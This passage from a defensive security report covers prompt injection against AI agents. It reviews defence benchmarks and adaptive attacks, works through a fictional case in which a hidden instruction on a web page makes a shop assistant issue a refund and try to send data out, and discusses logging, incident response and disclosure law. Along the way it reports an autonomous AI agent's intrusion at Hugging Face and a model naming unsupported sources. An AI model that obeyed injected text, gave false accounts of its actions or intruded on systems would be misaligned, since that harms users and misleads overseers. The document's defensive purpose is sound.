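Filters can help too. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 90 simulated office, software and marketplace tasks. One filter reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and the agents still completed 98% of harmless tasks. It worked best on text that gave orders (2.4% of attacks still succeeded) and worst on false statements of fact (12.1%). *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports two filters that each let through 7.5% of attacks, but agents completed 90% of their tasks with one and only 40% with the other.

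These defences do much worse when the attacker adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences based on special instructions, training, filters or hidden checks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time by repeatedly revising their attacks. Against one model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set. An automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios.

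Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and in some tests they let the attack use a filter's confidence scores, which the shop's attackers wouldn't have. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, a program that received only each attack's success rate and had six rounds to improve it. When a filter called PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose only to 4.6%, so the model behind the filter matters a lot. PIGuard also reduced the number of completed ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half.

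CaMeL is the best-known design that restricts actions regardless of what the model writes. Like *ToolFence*, it plans the task from the user's request alone, but one model writes the plan as a program. A separate model without tools extracts values from the outside text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, which rewording an injection doesn't change. It blocks a call if, for instance, the recipient of a payment came from an untrusted source.

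According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's own developers reported no successful injections of the kind it is designed to stop. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, it was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

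CaMeL reduced usefulness far more in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where attacks falsified a detail of a legitimate task. In one, a buyer cites an invented policy so that the agent refunds $1,074.99 instead of the authorised $899.99. Only 1.3% of such attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 13.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. Unfinished work probably explains part of the low attack rate, because an agent that rarely issues refunds will rarely issue a wrong one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points to one cause of the lost usefulness. CaMeL has to write its program before any tool returns output, so developers must document the format of that output in advance.

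Progent, another such design, checks each tool call against rules that a model writes for the task. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, found that it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that it may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Zhang and colleagues found that Progent gave almost no protection (15.4% of attacks succeeded, against 17.0% without it), because a falsified refund uses the same tool as a legitimate one and differs only in the amount.

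Restricting actions therefore works only if the rules cover the value the attacker wants to change. The kitchenware shop can do this easily because its assistant performs only a few known actions, and the refund service takes the amount from the order record, so a false policy in the chat can't raise it. This is harder for a general office assistant, because its users ask it to do whatever an email or a to-do list requires. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user let outside text determine the action, and 17.3% when the request specified everything.

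The evidence favours relying on checks in code to protect money and private data. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed in a test of more than 20,000 attacks. When the application's code checked outgoing replies, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily recognise a known secret but not every misleading answer, so a good model is still worth paying for because it reduces the harm that such checks miss.

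### Repeated attempts and zero successes

Suppose that each attack on the assistant has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance for a single attempt. For 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. An attacker with a script can make 100 attempts in an afternoon, and may need only one success.

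Attempts are rarely independent in practice, so the same 1% average success rate can produce very different results. If one in a hundred versions of the assistant accepts the attack every time and the others never do, an attacker who tries 100 times on one randomly chosen version still has only a 1% chance of success. If instead exactly one of 100 phrasings works and the attacker tries them all, the attack is certain to succeed.

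In a test by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much harder than others, so attackers succeeded early in the easy ones and kept failing in the rest. Averages can also hide differences between settings. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in the coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, VentureBeat reports. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

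A test with no successes doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3 divided by n. At that rate, a test of this size would still find no successes one time in twenty. The last column shows what the same rate would mean for an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts |
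|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Almost 100% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

If each of Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios counted as one independent attempt, the absence of any successful attack would still be compatible with a 90% chance of a break-in over 100 attempts. The true chance may be far lower, but the test is too small to show that. The table's figures also depend on real attackers trying the same kinds of attack as the tester. The shop may learn little more from ten refusals in one conversation than from one, and typed messages, however many the tester sends, cannot reveal a weakness that an attacker reaches through a delivery note.

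The shop can get better evidence about its refund service by leaving the model out of the test. The tester writes a script that sends tool calls to the orchestrator as if an attacker controlled every word the model produced. The script requests a refund on another customer's order, a refund of £101, and ten simultaneous refunds when only £100 of the hourly allowance remains. Code that compares two customer numbers returns the same result every time, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can cover the ownership rule. The simultaneous requests need many repetitions because their timing varies. The shop can rerun the script whenever its programmers change the refund service. Changing the model doesn't affect these results, but the shop then has to repeat the tests that go through the chat.

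## Detecting a compromise and reconstructing what happened

A tester tries only the attacks that someone has thought of. If a different attack works on the live assistant, the kitchenware shop's staff must notice it and find out how far it went, using only the records the shop was already keeping.

### What four observers can see

| Observer | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| User | The messages, the replies and any request for approval | Tool calls, fetched pages and network traffic |
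| Model | The text the orchestrator sends it | Anything that never enters that text |
| Operator | Whatever the orchestrator and the sandbox record | Events that nobody set them to record |
| Backend's owner | Each request, its credentials and its effect | The conversation that led to the request |

The ChatGPT runtime flaw shows how much the user's view of a compromise can differ from the operator's. In Check Point Research's medical demonstration, the user asked about the uploaded file. ChatGPT answered confidently that the file was stored only in a secure internal location, while the researchers' server was receiving data from it. Only OpenAI, as the operator, was in a position to observe the container's name lookups.

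A model asked about its own actions has no network log to consult, so it generates a likely answer from the conversation and its training. Even a model that accurately reported everything in its conversation would have missed the researchers' remote-shell commands, which bypassed the conversation. An injected instruction can also tell a model to deny an action. An admission is equally weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of an action that never happened. Investigators can treat a denial or an admission as a lead and check it against the records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs for this reason.

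### Why a compromise is hard to notice

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man points out that an incident involving a language model can look like ordinary malware or a stolen account, although its trigger and the evidence it leaves may differ.

An attacker who hijacks a chatbot acts with valid credentials, so the activity can look legitimate. In a fictional example from the six agencies, an attacker uses a procurement agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log shows routine actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection. Any stolen account poses this problem, but a hijacked chatbot can be harder to spot than a stolen password because its requests come from its usual server, whereas a thief often logs in from a new device or country.

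Losing evidence when a sandbox is deleted is also an old problem, at least for companies that run short-lived cloud machines. A chatbot makes it worse if every conversation gets its own sandbox and that sandbox is deleted when the customer leaves.

Attacking software with instructions in ordinary language is newer than attacking it with malicious code. A malware scanner can look for known code, but a message saying that an order arrived damaged reads the same whether an honest customer or an attacker wrote it. Con artists have long used ordinary language to deceive human staff, but investigators can at least ask an employee what they remember of the call.

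Engineers usually investigate a program by giving it the same input again, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt because its output is partly random and the pages it fetches may have changed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises operators to preserve the model's raw output because they may not be able to reproduce it.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing security tools detect a compromised agent that corrupts its own memory, instructions or settings. The study ran 55 attacks and 60 normal tasks on Linux.

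| Tool | What it looks for | Attacks detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| A small decision tree | Unusual sizes and timings of writes | 15 of the 23 it could assess | 3 of 60 |

Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. At Falco's rates, 1,000 runs would produce about 350 false alarms and 0.8 real ones, so staff would investigate roughly 450 alarms for each attack they found. The decision tree would raise only about 50 false alarms, but it couldn't assess most of the attacks. These rates are rough because the 60 normal runs came from only 20 scenarios.

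In 21 attacks and 21 matching normal runs, the system records always identified the changed file and the agent process that changed it. The records looked the same in both groups because the agent was allowed to make such changes.

The shop can reduce false alarms by watching for events that never happen in normal use. To do this, it can leave the markers its tester planted, such as the invented order and the unused domain name, in the live system. Staff also need a way to pass on odd complaints, because Microsoft warns that companies without suitable monitoring may first learn of an AI incident from customers or social media.

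### The records to keep

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 23 experts on what to record about a compromised agent. For a chatbot like the shop's, the paper's list and the one from the Coalition for Secure AI can be condensed into seven kinds of record.

| Record | What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model read | A copy of each piece, its source and the time | Where an instruction came from |
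| Model output | The raw reply and every tool call with its arguments | What the model requested |
| Processes | Each program started in the sandbox | Whether foreign code ran |
| Files and memories | Each one read, created, changed or deleted | What might survive the session |
| Network | Each connection and name lookup, including refused ones | Whether data left |
| Credentials | Whose identity each call used, and a label for the token | Whose authority the attacker had |
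| Versions | The model, standing instructions, orchestrator and tools | What to rebuild for a replay |

The log should contain a label for each token and never the token itself, because anyone who stole the log could use the tokens in it. A sandbox without a DNS resolver leaves no record of lookups, so the shop can give it a dummy resolver, a small program on the host that records every requested name and forwards none of them.

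Many applications record too little about where text came in. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, investigated a research assistant that had produced false information about a share price. Its log was enough to rule out an invented answer and a manipulated web page, leaving a poisoned document in its knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log didn't show which function call had loaded the document, and it eliminated only 377 of the 1,895 calls in the source code that could have brought in outside text.

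Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrowed the candidates to the right call in all eight incidents they tried. The tool works on applications whose code fixes the order of steps. They exclude applications where the model picks the next tool at run time, as the shop's assistant does, so the shop should record each piece of text where it enters.

### One identifier for the whole chain

These records are stored in different places, so the orchestrator needs to link them. It creates a trace identifier when a customer's message arrives and attaches it to every model call, tool call and backend request that follows. It also gives each step its own number and records the number of the step that started it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes the same structure for agents that delegate work to other agents.

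Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, measured what happens when such a link is missing, using the saved logs of agents working in a simulated bank. Before paying a bill, an agent might note that it had relied on "in-3", a label for one of its inputs. The researchers asked a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which record the label referred to. In 28 cases, the answer could be determined only from a table matching labels to records. Without the table, the model should have said it couldn't tell, but it named a source without support in 26 of the 28 cases. It happened to be right in 22 of them, so checking its answers against the truth would have hidden the problem. With the table, it gave a supported answer in 24 cases. A simple program that looked labels up in the table made no mistakes.

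A complete set of links shows that a text was in the model's input at the time of an action, but not that the text caused the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that investigators need at least these links, from each retrieved text to every later action.

The assistant must not be able to change these records. In another example from the six agencies, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The shop should send its logs to a separate system that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. Each entry can include a checksum of the one before it, so that altering an entry later causes a checksum mismatch.

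### How long to keep them

Storage is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Suppose a conversation needs ten model calls, and each adds 20 kilobytes of text. The orchestrator sends the whole text every time, so a log that stores every call in full takes

20 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,100 kilobytes.

At 1,000 conversations a day, a log that stores every piece in full each time it appears takes 198 gigabytes for 180 days of records, or 1,100 kilobytes per conversation. A log that stores each piece once and refers to it by checksum takes 36 gigabytes, or 200 kilobytes per conversation. A shop can afford the storage for either method.

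The greater drawback of keeping logs is the risk to privacy, because they hold customers' addresses, complaints and spreadsheets, which an intruder could steal. Microsoft notes that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention also reduce the evidence available after an attack, and advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though a shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, those rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest, and six months may be too short for a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually.

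The shop could keep full texts for 30 days, and keep trace identifiers, tool names, amounts and the checksums of fetched text for a year. An alarm would suspend deletion for the sessions involved. After 30 days, the engineers could still find every session in which the chatbot had read a known malicious passage, but they couldn't identify new malicious passages. They should compute a checksum for each paragraph rather than each page, because changing a single date would alter the whole page's checksum.

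### A fictional refund, step by step

Suppose a toaster manufacturer's site is on the shop's list of permitted sites, and its recall page lets visitors post questions. An outsider has hidden an instruction in one of the questions. A customer opens her order for a £45 toaster and asks the shop's assistant whether the toaster is being recalled. These are the records for her message, all with the same trace identifier.

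| Time | Step | Started by | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | 1 | – | Orchestrator | Customer 318 asks whether her toaster is being recalled. |
| 14:02:12 | 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | The model calls the web fetcher with the recall page's address. |
| 14:02:13 | 3 | 2 | Web fetcher | The page arrives. The fetcher saves a copy and keeps it in a cache for a day. |
| 14:02:17 | 4 | 3 | Orchestrator | The model, whose input now includes the page, calls Python with a short program. |
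| 14:02:18 | 5 | 4 | Sandbox | The program requests a long name under an unknown domain. The dummy resolver records it and raises an alarm. |
| 14:02:21 | 6 | 5 | Orchestrator | The model calls the refund function with the reason "arrived damaged". |
| 14:02:22 | 7 | 6 | Refund service | The customer owns the order and £45 is within the limits, so the money goes to her card. |
| 14:02:25 | 8 | 7 | Orchestrator | The assistant replies that the toaster isn't being recalled. |

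The chat transcript contains only steps 1 and 8. It looks like a successful conversation and doesn't show that a refund took place. If the customer later asks why she received £45, an employee with the transcript and the bank statement could suspect a colleague's mistake, a fault in the refund service, an error by the model or a false claim by the customer. Asking the assistant would probably add to the confusion, because it might say that she had reported damage, which is the reason given in its own tool call.

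The refund service's record rules out a colleague or a missing ownership check as the cause. The orchestrator's record shows that the model requested the refund although the customer had never mentioned damage. The saved page contains the hidden instruction. The sandbox's record shows an attempt to send data out, which failed because the dummy resolver forwards nothing.

An engineer can then test whether the page caused the refund. She rebuilds the assistant in an isolated copy with the recorded versions and runs the conversation 50 times with the saved page and 50 times with the hidden passage removed. If the model requests a refund in 31 runs with the passage and in none without it, the difference is far too large to be chance, although the true rate without the passage could still be as high as about 6%. If the model company has replaced the model since the incident, the replay tests only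 the new one. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents an automated method for finding the texts that led an agent to act, which could help when a model has read dozens of documents. These tests can't establish who posted the question or what they hoped to gain.

The alarm came three seconds before the refund request. If it had frozen the session automatically, the shop would have kept its £45, and a false alarm would only have delayed one customer's answer.

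### Using a model to investigate

Reading such logs by hand is slow, and investigators increasingly use models to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, not a hijacked chatbot, which the company detected and analysed largely with AI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were responsible and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the commercial models that investigators first tried couldn't distinguish them from an attacker. They switched to an open-weight model on their own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A security team should check in advance whether its chosen model will analyse attack records.

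*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk snapshots and security reports from ten compromised machines. The models reliably investigated problems that had triggered alerts but struggled to find intrusions that had not. None of the models fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

Attackers can also use the logs to mislead the investigator's model, because they choose some of the text that gets logged. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Planted text misled it much more often when it was summarising logs than when it was classifying them or recommending repairs. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) examines similar attacks on police-style digital investigations. The shop's engineers can let a model suggest where to look, as long as it has no tools that change anything and they check each finding against the original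 record.

### The response, in order

Finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), so every system needs a plan for operating in the meantime. The shop's plan is to let the assistant keep answering questions about orders while employees handle every refund. The engineer starts this plan at 14:10 and then works through six steps.

1. *Cut egress.* She blocks outbound traffic from the sandboxes and the web fetcher, because she can't get data back once it has left.
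2. *Revoke tokens.* She cancels the customer's session token and any credential that the affected components could read, then checks that the old ones no longer work. Cline's staff skipped that check. The payment token is in the refund service, which shows no sign of intrusion, but replacing it is cheap.
3. *Preserve the environment.* She takes a snapshot of the sandbox, including its memory, and copies the logs and the cached page to storage that the assistant can't reach. The alarm has already suspended the sandbox's automatic deletion.
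4. *Clear stored state.* She deletes the cached page, which would otherwise go on reaching customers for a day even if the manufacturer removed the question. She also removes any memories, files and scheduled tasks from the affected sessions. If she has to restore a backup, it must be one that the assistant couldn't write to. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, backups under the agent's own account did not survive an attack that targeted them, while protected ones restored the files every time. Restoring also discards honest changes made since the backup.
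5. *Search for the same text elsewhere.* She looks for the hidden passage's checksum in every session. Suppose 14 customers' sessions read it and three of those led to refunds, £127 in total. She also searches for the unknown domain name, in case the attacker posted a reworded version on another site.
6. *Notify.* The shop tells the three customers and the manufacturer, whose page may be misleading other companies' assistants too. If personal data had left, the shop might also have to inform a regulator. Deadlines differ by country and industry, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends asking a lawyer.

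Official advice differs on the order of the first three steps. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while *SoK* lists revoking credentials and blocking traffic before taking snapshots. The shop can mostly avoid the conflict, because closing a network route changes little inside the sandbox. Deleting the sandbox or resetting the assistant's memory would destroy evidence, so those steps must wait until the copies are made. If a snapshot takes only a few seconds, the engineer may as well take it first.

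Employees keep handling refunds until the shop has fixed the weakness, for instance by making the customer confirm each refund with a button outside the chat. *SoK* advises turning every incident into a permanent test. The shop can use the saved recall page as one such test, which it passes if the model's refund request does not result in a payment.

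## Why compromises rarely become public, and how to read the ones that do

In the toaster example, a level 2 compromise, text on a manufacturer's page made the shop's assistant pay out £127 that no customer had asked for. The public would almost certainly never hear of it. The engineers repaired the weakness on the shop's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. No personal data left the shop, so the shop did not have to inform a regulator. Its accounts would show three mistaken refunds, and without the alarm the shop itself might not have discovered the compromise.

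Compromises at large companies can go unreported for the same reasons, and sometimes because a contract requires secrecy. Anyone judging whether a chatbot is secure has to allow for this, because a short list of known attacks may mean either that attacks are rare or that few become public.

### How a compromise stays out of the public record

Some compromises go unnoticed for weeks, as when Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers. People who do notice a compromise may have reasons to keep quiet. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, discusses the fake job interview that preceded the Binance theft. An engineer who realises that a recruiter's coding test contained malware can report it only by admitting that he was job hunting on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this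 happened at Binance. He advises employers to promise in advance not to punish such reports.

Other compromises are known only to the operator. The operator of a hosted chatbot can fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone, whereas the maker of installed software usually has to disclose the flaw to persuade customers to update. When Check Point Research reported the ChatGPT runtime flaw, OpenAI had already found the underlying problem. If no outside researcher had found it, OpenAI could have repaired it without the public learning that a supposedly offline container could leak medical details.

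Even when a compromise is written up in detail, confidentiality can hide whose system it was. The security company Quarkslab tested a customer's live system and got from an ordinary account to an administrator's. It couldn't name the customer, so it demonstrated the flaws on a mock-up, an invented medical assistant called FailMed AI. The assistant's replies could contain scripts, which ran in the user's browser and could read the cookie that kept the user logged in. At first this worked only in the tester's own conversation. But every conversation had a predictable web address, and the server didn't check who was requesting it. The tester could send an administrator a link to the conversation, and the administrator's browser would run the script and expose the administrator's login cookie.

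An engineer can learn enough from the mock-up to check another chatbot for the same chain, but the customer's users can't tell whether the article concerns them, whether the real system held medical data, or whether anyone had used the flaws before Quarkslab did. Outsiders can't repeat the original test either, because the model the customer used is no longer available and Quarkslab had to substitute a custom one.

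A compromise can also be recorded as an ordinary breach. The Maine Attorney General's listing for Instagram describes the breach as "Other", and only the attached letter mentions an AI-assisted tool. A researcher who counted chatbot incidents by the form's categories would miss it. In its first statement, Binance blamed a compromised laptop, and it mentioned its internal AI tool only in the report it published four days later.

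Victims often can't tell how their accounts were taken over. Someone who loses an Instagram account finds that the password has changed, but can't see that a chatbot sent the reset link. Such losses were common before Meta had a support chatbot. A letter to Meta from the National Association of Attorneys General (2024) described the frequency of account takeovers on Meta's platforms as "in a league of its own". With takeovers already so frequent, a few hundred extra complaints a day could easily look like part of the usual volume.

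### Three timelines

| Case | Start or report | Repair | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Reported 16 December 2025 | First fix 23 December; stronger protections by 30 January 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT runtime | Check Point gives no date for its report | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| Instagram | Attacks began 17 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | Press reports within days; total on 5 June 2026 |

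The Codex dates come from Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, which has the fullest timeline. Other accounts differ slightly. The Hacker News (2026) dates the patch to 5 February, but Hackread lists that as the day OpenAI rated the flaw critical. SecurityWeek dates the report to late December.

The public learned of the Codex flaw 104 days after BeyondTrust reported it and 59 days after OpenAI strengthened its protections. It learned of the ChatGPT runtime flaw 38 days after the repair. Until then, users had no reason to check their GitHub accounts for unfamiliar activity or to think about what they had uploaded. Official warnings were delayed too. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, came out on 1 April, two days after the researchers published.

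The Instagram case became public much faster because outsiders were already exploiting the flaw and showing one another how. According to Gizmodo, the first press reports did not include the total number of people affected. That number came from a legal notice Meta filed in Maine, where the form has a field for everyone affected. Meta entered 20,225, including 30 people in Maine. Its letter to Nebraska gives only the number of affected users in that state, 37. Meta filed the Maine form late on a Friday, and this week in security had published the total by the next day.

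It is less clear where those 20,225 people live. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats the figure as an American total, but the state counts suggest otherwise. Maine and Nebraska have about 1% of the US population between them, and 67 affected users. If the attackers had taken American accounts evenly across the country, the US total would be about

67 ÷ 0.01 = 6,700,

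or a third of the reported figure. The rest would then be abroad. This is a rough estimate, because attackers looking for famous accounts may have found fewer of them in two small states.

### Flaws in hosted services and the CVE catalogue

Security teams track flaws largely by their CVE numbers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also uses these numbers in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, as Tenable explains, so a flaw without one can't appear there even if attackers are exploiting it.

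The catalogue used to exclude most hosted chatbots because an older rule, which the Cloud Security Alliance criticised, allowed numbers only for software that customers install or control. Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* ended that restriction in August 2024. The current version, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. It bars the organisations that assign numbers from refusing one solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI.

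The rules still leave large gaps. They recommend assigning a number but don't require it, and they apply only to flaws that someone has published or is expected to publish, so a flaw that everyone involved keeps quiet about won't appear in the catalogue. The rules also advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, so a newly worded injection that gets past a filter usually won't qualify.

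Most mistakes in a single company's own chatbot won't be listed in the CVE catalogue either. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security policy, quotes guidance that CISA issued to federal agencies in August 2026. CISA told them that the catalogue is not comprehensive, that flaws in a web service's unique configuration often don't qualify, and that agencies should repair them anyway. The kitchenware shop should also repair any flaw its tester finds.

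Practice varies between companies. Google Cloud assigns CVE numbers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, and tags them as affecting hosted-only services, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. But on a security mailing list, someone complained that two CVE numbers for a hosted product had been withdrawn even though the vendor acknowledged the flaws. A correspondent signing as Art replied that the current rules would have allowed both numbers to stay, with that same tag.

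Two flaws in installed versions of OpenAI's Codex received CVE numbers, but the branch-name flaw on OpenAI's servers apparently did not. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes CVE-2026-19593, which let a malicious folder run code. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) records an earlier flaw in the command-line tool. SecurityV0 (2026), a security vendor, states that the branch-name flaw got no number because OpenAI handled the report through Bugcrowd, a company that manages rewards for people who find flaws.

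SecurityV0 is an imperfect source for this. Its analysis focuses on the danger of long-lived tokens, which it offers to find for customers, but SecurityWeek reports that the token BeyondTrust found expired quickly. However, Hackread, The Hacker News and SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* give no CVE number for the flaw either. A statement from BeyondTrust or OpenAI would settle the question.

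Under the current rules, a flaw like this one should get a number, because it could do significant harm and users of the affected product may need to assess their risk. If a supplier refuses to give a published flaw a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must review the case. MITRE, which helps run the programme, can then assign the number itself (MITRE, 2026).

### Which laws require a report

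A company may have to report a compromise under several laws at once, or under none. The table describes these laws as adopted. Several are being revised, so a company should check the current text with a lawyer.

| Law | Reporting applies from | Trigger | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws, such as Maine's | Varies by state | An outsider obtains residents' personal data | The people affected and, in many states, the attorney general |
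| EU and UK data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | The regulator, within 72 hours; the people affected, if the risk is high |
| US securities rules | December 2023 | A listed company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors | The public, within four business days of that decision |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
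| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | The state's emergency office, usually within 15 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Attackers exploit a flaw in a digital product, or a severe incident affects its security | National authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The scale of the Instagram attacks became public through data-breach laws, which applied because strangers had probably entered identifiable people's accounts. The laws would not have applied to the Codex or ChatGPT demonstrations if, as is usual, the researchers stole only their own test data. The laws also differ in how much the public sees. Maine puts its filings online, where journalists can read them, but companies often report to European data protection regulators privately.

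Whether securities rules require disclosure depends on the size of the loss relative to the company. A theft of $6 billion would be material to almost any listed company, but Meta could reasonably conclude that 20,000 compromised accounts were not material. A company that files has to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It doesn't have to provide technical details that would hamper its response, so investors may learn about a breach without learning that a chatbot was involved.

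The two AI laws are less relevant than they sound. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. A leaked conversation might qualify as a rights violation, but a string of false refunds would not be a serious incident. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this duty will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

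SB 53 covers developers of the largest models. Its critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. One threshold for catastrophic risk is a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The Binance theft was six times that, but a theft counts only if a frontier model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and the published accounts don't suggest that one did. The state's emergency office keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

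The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring reports about exploited flaws themselves. According to *Policy Pulse*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The Act covers software and devices that companies sell, and the remote services those products need. It generally won't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it would cover a coding agent installed on a laptop.

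These laws apply when personal data leaks, investors lose enough money, somebody suffers serious harm or a product on the market has an exploited flaw. A stranger's text making a chatbot misuse its authority is not enough on its own. If an attacker takes £5,000 from the kitchenware shop in false refunds, the shop can treat it as a private loss.

### The case for delaying details

Vendors have good reasons to hold back details while a flaw is unfixed. If Meta had described the faulty password reset on 20 April, many more people could have exploited it. For installed software, the danger continues after the vendor publishes a fix, because customers need time to install it. The CVE Program says that disclosure policies commonly include a period of secrecy before publication. The flaw in the installed version of Codex was reported on 2 June 2026, and the public advisory came 100 days later.

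A flaw in Citrix network equipment illustrates the risks of both detailed and incomplete disclosure. *Policy Pulse* reports that Citrix published the flaw on 30 June 2026 and described its effect as a denial of service, meaning that a device could stop working. On 14 August, the security company watchTowr showed that the flaw allowed remote code execution and published a working demonstration. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws twelve days later, on 26 August. Vendors can cite that timing to argue that publishing details helps attackers, though it doesn't prove that the demonstration led to the exploitation. But for the six weeks before the demonstration, customers had a poor basis for deciding how urgently to update.

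Once a provider has repaired a hosted chatbot, the original attack no longer works on anyone, so there is less reason to keep delaying publication. But the vendor may still need time to look for related attacks. BeyondTrust, for example, found that its branch-name technique also exposed a second type of token through Codex's code reviews. Other companies may have made the same mistake and not yet fixed it. Confidentiality can also encourage testing, since a company may be more willing to let Quarkslab attack its live system if Quarkslab promises not to name the company.

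Delaying publication does little good if the vendor isn't using the time to work on a fix. On 3 June 2026, the security company Adversa AI told xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, about an attack that could leak a user's name, rough location and prompts. According to *Policy Pulse*, xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix and didn't answer two reminders in August. Adversa published on 20 August, eleven weeks after it told xAI.

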